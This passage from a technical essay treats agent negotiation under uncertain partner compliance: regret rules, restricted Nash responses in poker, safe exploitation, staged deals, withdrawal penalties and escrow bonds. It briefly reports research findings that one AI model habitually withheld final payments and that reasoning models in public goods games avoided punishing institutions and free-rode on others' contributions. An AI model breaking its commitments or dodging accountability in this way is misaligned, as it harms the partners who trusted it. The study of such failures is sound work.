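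A player can lose as many points by punishing too much as by trusting too much. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player who keeps cooperating with a persistent defector gets 0 in each round instead of 1, and one who keeps punishing a partner that would return to cooperation gets 1 instead of 2.

Duffy and colleagues found that the more supply centres a model held in *Diplomacy*, the more it rated the other players as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. Some of that suspicion is reasonable, since the other players have good reason to unite against whoever is ahead. The ratings alone can't show how many useful alliances the leading models gave up.

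Needless refusal is easier to identify when deals are binding and researchers know what each deal is worth. In TASMAN, hard bargainers voted down packages that would have left them better off. In Li and colleagues' audit, every scenario had at least one deal that both sides should have accepted, so all six negotiations that ended without agreement were avoidable. Those six were less than 4% of the total, and the models lost far more value through poor agreements than through refusing.

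Changing a model's default attitude with a prompt won't solve the problem for every partner. Liu and colleagues tried seven prompts, including ones that told the model to be cunning, value fairness or reciprocate, and found that none was best against all the others. They also proved that no negotiating policy can be best against every possible partner. For any agent, there could be a partner who makes a deal only after receiving the message that the agent is least likely to send.

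## Planning when the estimate of compliance may be wrong

No negotiating policy is best against every partner, so an agent also needs a way to choose a deal when it doubts its estimate of $p$, the probability that the partner will comply. It can choose more cautiously among the deals on offer or ask for a deal whose result depends less on $p$.

### Two rules for an uncertain estimate

Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Deal X is worth $30p$ on average, deal Y is worth $9+11p$, and staying out is worth 10. The *regret* of a choice is how much less it earns than the best choice at the same $p$.

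| | Value at $p=0.2$ | Value at $p=0.8$ | Regret at 0.2 | Regret at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 24 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Y | 11.2 | 17.8 | 0 | 6.2 |
| No deal | 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 14 |

An agent that follows the *worst-case rule* compares the lowest values, which are 6, 11.2 and 10, and signs Y. An agent that follows the *minimax regret rule* compares the largest regrets, which are 5.2, 6.2 and 14, and signs X. (Values change in a straight line with $p$, so the largest regret is always at one end of the range.)

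An agent using the worst-case rule considers only $p=0.2$, whereas one using the regret rule considers both ends of the range. X is worth $19p-9$ more than Y, so the regret-rule agent chooses X when the midpoint of the range is above 9/19, or about 0.47. Here the midpoint is 0.5, so it chooses X. In effect, the worst-case agent plans for a partner who complies 20% of the time, and the regret-rule agent plans for one who complies half the time.

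Planning for the worst makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever the agent loses. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for it by assuming that the opponent will reason and act well whatever the agent does. The rule is also sensible when a loss of 10 would ruin the agent. It is harder to defend with an ordinary trading partner, and it makes the agent refuse more deals as its knowledge gets worse. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst result from Y is 9, so the agent stays at home.

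The regret rule suits an agent that makes many deals and minds a missed gain as much as a loss. Its weakness is that an option the agent rejects can still change its choice. Suppose somebody else offers the agent a guaranteed 13. The largest regret from taking it is 11, so the agent turns it down. But the offer also raises X's largest regret from 5.2 to 7, so the agent now signs Y instead of X. Nash's bargaining solution rules out this kind of reversal.

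### A model that the agent only partly believes

Poker researchers face a harder version of this problem, because an opponent makes many different decisions in each hand. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent, but it does not take full advantage of a weak one. The best response to a model of the opponent wins more if the model is right, but may lose heavily if it is wrong.

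Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), introduced a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability $w$ and is otherwise free to play in whatever way hurts the agent most. At $w=0$ the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and at $w=1$ it trusts the model completely, as a Baseline Negotiator trusts its partners. The method has four steps:

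1. Watch the opponent play, usually for five million hands, and count how often it chooses each action in each situation. Where there are no observations, assume that it calls, which means matching the current bet.
2. Modify the game so that each hand starts with a hidden random draw. With probability $w$, the draw forces the opponent to follow the model for that hand. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as two copies of the game, where only the opponent knows which copy it is in.
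3. Have a learning program play both sides of the modified game over and over, until neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.
4. Use the agent's side of the solution in the real game.

The full game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands together, which left about 6.5 billion. Solving the modified game then took less than a day on one processor.

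Let $v$ be the value of the game, $g$ the agent's gain above $v$ if the opponent follows the model, and $\varepsilon$ its loss below $v$ against the most damaging opponent. This $\varepsilon$ is the strategy's exploitability. In the modified game the agent earns, on average,

$$w(v+g)+(1-w)(v-\varepsilon).$$

An equilibrium strategy would guarantee at least $v$ in this game too, so the agent's best choice cannot earn less than $v$. It follows that

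$$\varepsilon \le \frac{w}{1-w}\,g.$$

At $w=0.5$ the agent never risks more than it stands to gain, while at $w=0.9$ it may risk nine times as much.

Johanson and colleagues also proved that no strategy with an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ or less can gain more against the model than the one the agent chooses. Such a strategy would score higher on the first term of the sum and no lower on the second, so the agent would have chosen it instead. Each value of $w$ therefore gives a point on the best possible curve of gain against exploitability.

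In poker, that curve rises steeply and then flattens, so an agent can avoid most of the risk by giving up a small part of the gain. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapts the method to games that are too large to solve in one piece. At $w=0.5$, exploitability could in principle equal the gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

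The trade-off is worse in other games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent predicts heads, acts on the prediction with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise picks a side at random. If the prediction is right, the agent earns $\lambda$ on average, a shortfall of $1-\lambda$ from the 1 it could have won. If the opponent always shows tails, the agent loses $\lambda$ on average, a shortfall of $1+\lambda$. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can improve on this. The trade-off is probably better in poker, because a best response takes many large risks for small extra gains, and the agent can give those up first.

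### Poker results

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em, with $w$ set so that exploitability was close to 100 *millibets* per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The table compares three ways of playing against four target programs. The last three columns show average results against seven other programs, including the equilibrium player.

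| Target | Best response | Restricted response | Equilibrium | Best response, others | Restricted, others | Equilibrium, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −30 | 50 | 54 |

The best response to A60 won a very large amount from A60 but lost to every other program. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60, still six times what the equilibrium player won, and roughly broke even with the rest. Against S1399, a fairly strong program, the restricted response kept nearly all of the best response's gain. But the restricted responses earned less than the equilibrium player against opponents they weren't designed for.

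An agent rarely has a model of the exact opponent it will meet. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a player that chose among four prepared responses according to how well each was working, and entered it in matches of 1,000 hands. With restricted responses, it won more on average than the equilibrium player, even against two programs it had no model of. It did badly against those two when it used best responses instead.

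Later work lets the weight depend on the evidence. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, set it separately for each decision, so that an agent can rely on the model where it has many observations and play safely where it has few. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, start from equilibrium play and change the model only when statistics show that the opponent clearly departs from equilibrium, and then they assume the smallest departure that fits the data. The agent then tries increasing values of $w$. Before it uses a new strategy, it calculates exactly how much that strategy could lose to the worst possible opponent, and discards the strategy if that loss exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but the expected loss stays within the budget.

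Li and Huang tested this on 24 programmed opponents in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. Against one opponent, a weight of 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Across all opponents, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a cautious rule that waited for firm proof before departing from equilibrium. That rule never departed from equilibrium against the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. A simpler alternative, switching at random between the equilibrium strategy and a best response, exceeded the loss budget by a factor of 13.6. The exact check only works in games small enough to search completely, so it can't be used for conversations.

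### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some possible loss from the start. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent's mistakes without its expected payoff ever falling below the value of the game. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

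The method depends on *gifts*, which are moves that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total $k$ of the gifts it has received, starting at zero. Before each hand it works out the best response to its model and how far below $v$ that response could fall. If the possible loss is no more than $k$, it plays the response. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy. Afterwards it updates the total:

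$$k_{\text{new}} = k + u - v,$$

where $u$ is the agent's expected result against the most damaging strategy that fits what the opponent just did. Lucky cards therefore don't count as gifts.

Suppose the value of a game is 0 and the opponent makes a mistake worth 3 chips. The agent has a response that could win a lot but could also lose 5, so it waits. A second mistake raises $k$ to 6, and the agent tries the response. If the opponent was only pretending to be weak and now makes the most damaging reply, $k$ falls to 1. The agent is still ahead, because the opponent gave up 6 chips while pretending and won back only 5.

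Some games, such as matching pennies, offer no gifts. Heads and tails do equally well against an agent that chooses at random, so the opponent can't make a mistake that earns such an agent anything extra. In large games, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the agent already has. This guarantee is weaker, but an agent can use it in practice.

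An agent may also want to take small risks just to learn about its opponent. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same limit to these experiments as to every other strategy. For each hand, the worst-case expected result can be no more than a fixed amount below that of the agent's starting strategy.

### From poker to trade

For a deal like X or Y, the restricted response simply replaces $p$ with $wp$, because a breach is the worst thing the partner can do, and a partner who is free to hurt the agent always breaches. If the agent estimates $p$ as 0.8 from a partner's record and gives that record a weight of 0.75, it plans for 0.6 and signs X. With a weight of 0.5, it plans for 0.4 and signs Y. A designer can set the weight anywhere from 1, which trusts the record fully, to 0, which assumes a breach.

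But a trading partner who departs from its record is usually pursuing its own interests, which may or may not hurt the agent. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) allows for this in games that are not zero-sum or have several players. It assumes that each opponent does whatever hurts the agent most with some fixed probability, and otherwise does what is best for itself. A supplier with a strong reason to deliver would then default only in the first case. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, gives the agent separate settings for its confidence in a prediction and for how much it is willing to lose if the prediction is wrong. An agent willing to lose 1 could sign Y but not X, however confident it was.

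An equilibrium strategy is a safe fallback in a two-player zero-sum game because no opponent can push the player's average result below the value of the game. Where both sides can gain, or where there are seven players as in *Diplomacy*, it may do badly if the others don't play their equilibrium strategies too. An agent in those games can use its no-deal value as the floor instead, if its partner can't lower that value. In the repeated ultimatum game, the receiver's floor was zero, so it gave up a lot by falling back on it.

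A gift also means something different in trade than in poker. Suppose the agent signs Y and the partner complies. The agent has earned 10 more than its no-deal value, exactly what it could lose on X, so it could now sign X and be sure of doing no worse over the two deals than if it had made neither. But the partner didn't make a mistake by keeping its promise, and may have profited from Y as well. A poker opponent who feigns weakness loses chips by doing so, whereas a partner who plans to cheat can profit from the honest deals that come first, so it may still come out ahead even though the agent is no worse off.

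The first time the agent signs Y, it also has to put 1 at risk with no earlier surplus to cover it. A poker player collects gifts while playing its safe strategy, but an agent that stays safe by refusing every deal collects nothing.

### Dividing a deal into stages

The agent can try to change the terms instead of estimating $p$ more carefully. Suppose the parties divide X into five equal stages, each worth 6 to the agent if the partner complies and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gives up 2 of its no-deal value for each stage it takes part in. It leaves after the first breach and earns 2 elsewhere for each remaining stage.

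| First breach | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's total | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

The most that the agent can lose, compared with staying out, has fallen from 10 to 2. If the partner will either cheat at once or comply throughout, the agent should accept when

$$30p+8(1-p)>10,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 1/11 instead of 1/3. For $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the staged deal is worth between 12.4 and 25.6. That beats Y and no deal at every point in the range, so the worst-case and regret rules now agree.

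Staging a deal only helps if the agent can return to its alternative partway through. If it has to turn down another buyer for good when it signs, an immediate breach still leaves it with nothing. Some deals also can't be divided into stages, such as support for a single attack in *Diplomacy*.

A well-known objection is that the partner has no further business to lose in the last stage, so it may as well cheat. If both sides foresee this, the partner has no reason to comply in the fourth stage either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. GPT-5.6-Sol habitually withheld the final catering payment, which shows that the last stage is a real weak point. But it met most of its earlier obligations, so its agreements did not break down all the way back to the first stage.

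One reply is that the agent is still better off, because even if the argument is right and the partner cheats at the first opportunity, the agent loses 2 instead of 10. If the partner waits until the last stage, the agent finishes with 24. Another reply is to conceal or randomise which stage is last, so that the partner always has some future business to protect.

The parties can also make the last stages smaller. Suppose cheating on a stage of size $s$ gains the partner $s$ more than completing it would, each completed stage earns the partner half the stage's size, and a partner caught cheating loses 1 in reputation. The last stage can then be no larger than 1. The stage before it can be 1.5, because a partner that cheats there also loses the profit of 0.5 from the last stage. Each stage's limit is one and a half times the limit of the stage after it, so seven shrinking stages are enough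 for a deal of size 30. However, the first stage would have to be about 9, and if the partner cheated immediately, the agent would lose about 3 of its no-deal value, compared with 2 under equal stages. Shrinking stages work best against a partner who calculates, while small early stages are better for testing a stranger.

Software can plan such schedules. Sandholm described eMediator, a 1999 electronic commerce server with a tool that divides an exchange into chunks so that anonymous parties can complete it without enforcement. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* examines more generally when an exchange can be safe without a trusted third party, and when it needs one that steps in only if something goes wrong.

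A deposit can offset the temptation to cheat that remains at the end. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes a game in which both players put down 2 before choosing whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. Without the deposit, a player who cheats a cooperator would get 5 and leave the other with 0. With it, the cheater loses the 2 and ends up with 3, while the victim gets 2. Cheating a cooperator therefore yields the same 3 as cooperating, and a larger deposit would make cooperating strictly better. The benchmark also includes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and records whether models cheat near the end.

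### Agreeing on a price for withdrawal

A partner that meant to comply may still want to leave a deal because something better has come up. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed allowing this through a *levelled-commitment contract*, in which the parties agree on a price and on a penalty for each side. Either can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other.

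Suppose a partner who withdraws from X must pay the agent $f$. The agent then gets $f$ instead of 0, and the acceptance threshold becomes

$$\frac{10-f}{30-f}.$$

A penalty of 5 lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5. With a penalty of 10, the agent can sign with anyone who is sure to pay it.

Freedom to withdraw can make a deal possible where no binding contract would work. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a client needs a task done and a supplier could do it, but each may get a better offer elsewhere. The client expects to find another supplier at a price from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. The supplier expects other work at a price from 0 to 110, with an average of 55. The client won't commit to paying more than 50 and the supplier won't commit to accepting less than 55, so they can't agree on a binding price.

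Suppose they set a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 for the client and 20 for the supplier. Each learns its own outside offer before deciding whether to withdraw, and the supplier decides first. The client leaves if it finds somebody who charges less than 22.5, since 22.5 plus the 30 penalty is 52.5. This happens 22.5% of the time.

The supplier leaves only for outside offers above about 87, rather than for any offer above 72.5, because the client might leave first. With an outside offer of 80, the supplier would earn 60 by leaving. If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the client will leave first, in which case the supplier takes the outside offer and collects 30, for a total of 110. Otherwise it earns 52.5. Staying is therefore worth 65.4 on average, which is more than the 60 it would earn by leaving.

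This waiting wastes some good opportunities, because each side may stay in a contract it would rather leave, hoping that the other will pay to end it. Both still gain overall, with the client paying 45.8 on average instead of 50 and the supplier receiving 61.7 instead of 55. Sandholm and Lesser also point out that if outside offers have limits, a high enough penalty makes a contract fully binding, so the best levelled-commitment contract is never worse than the best binding one.

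A contract can instead list the events that excuse each party, such as a failed harvest. Sandholm and Lesser argue that such lists often fail because the parties may not foresee every event, the number of combinations of events can become enormous, and a party that alone can see an event may lie about it. A fixed penalty avoids the last problem because the importer receives compensation whether or not the exporter's shortage was real. But an honest exporter with bad luck pays the same penalty as one that found a better customer, so it may ask for a higher price.

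Someone must still collect the penalty. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft internet standard for trade between AI agents, combines staged payment with a bond that the seller puts up in advance. The buyer deposits the price with a payment service, which releases part of it as the seller delivers each piece of work. Anyone can then challenge the work for a limited time. If a challenge succeeds, the service takes back any payments the seller has not yet spent and confiscates the bond. The challenger gets its costs and a small reward, and the rest of the bond goes to neither party. The bond therefore gives the seller a reason to comply, but unlike Sandholm and Lesser's penalty, it does little to compensate the buyer.

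### Tests on language-model agents

Li and Huang's experiments, like most work on restricted responses, use card games. Recent tests on language models mostly examine how to make agreements safer, rather than how an agent should plan when $p$ is uncertain. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly punishments or a court that checked complaints against public records. Staging only limits the victim's loss, while a guarantee of this kind removes it.

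If deposits or withdrawal penalties are optional, the agents most likely to cheat may decline them. In public goods games covered by the same review, reasoning models often stayed out of an institution that could punish free riders and took advantage of other players' contributions, while some models without reasoning joined it and cooperated. The other side could treat a refusal as evidence about $p$, but an honest partner may also refuse because it can't afford to have money tied up.
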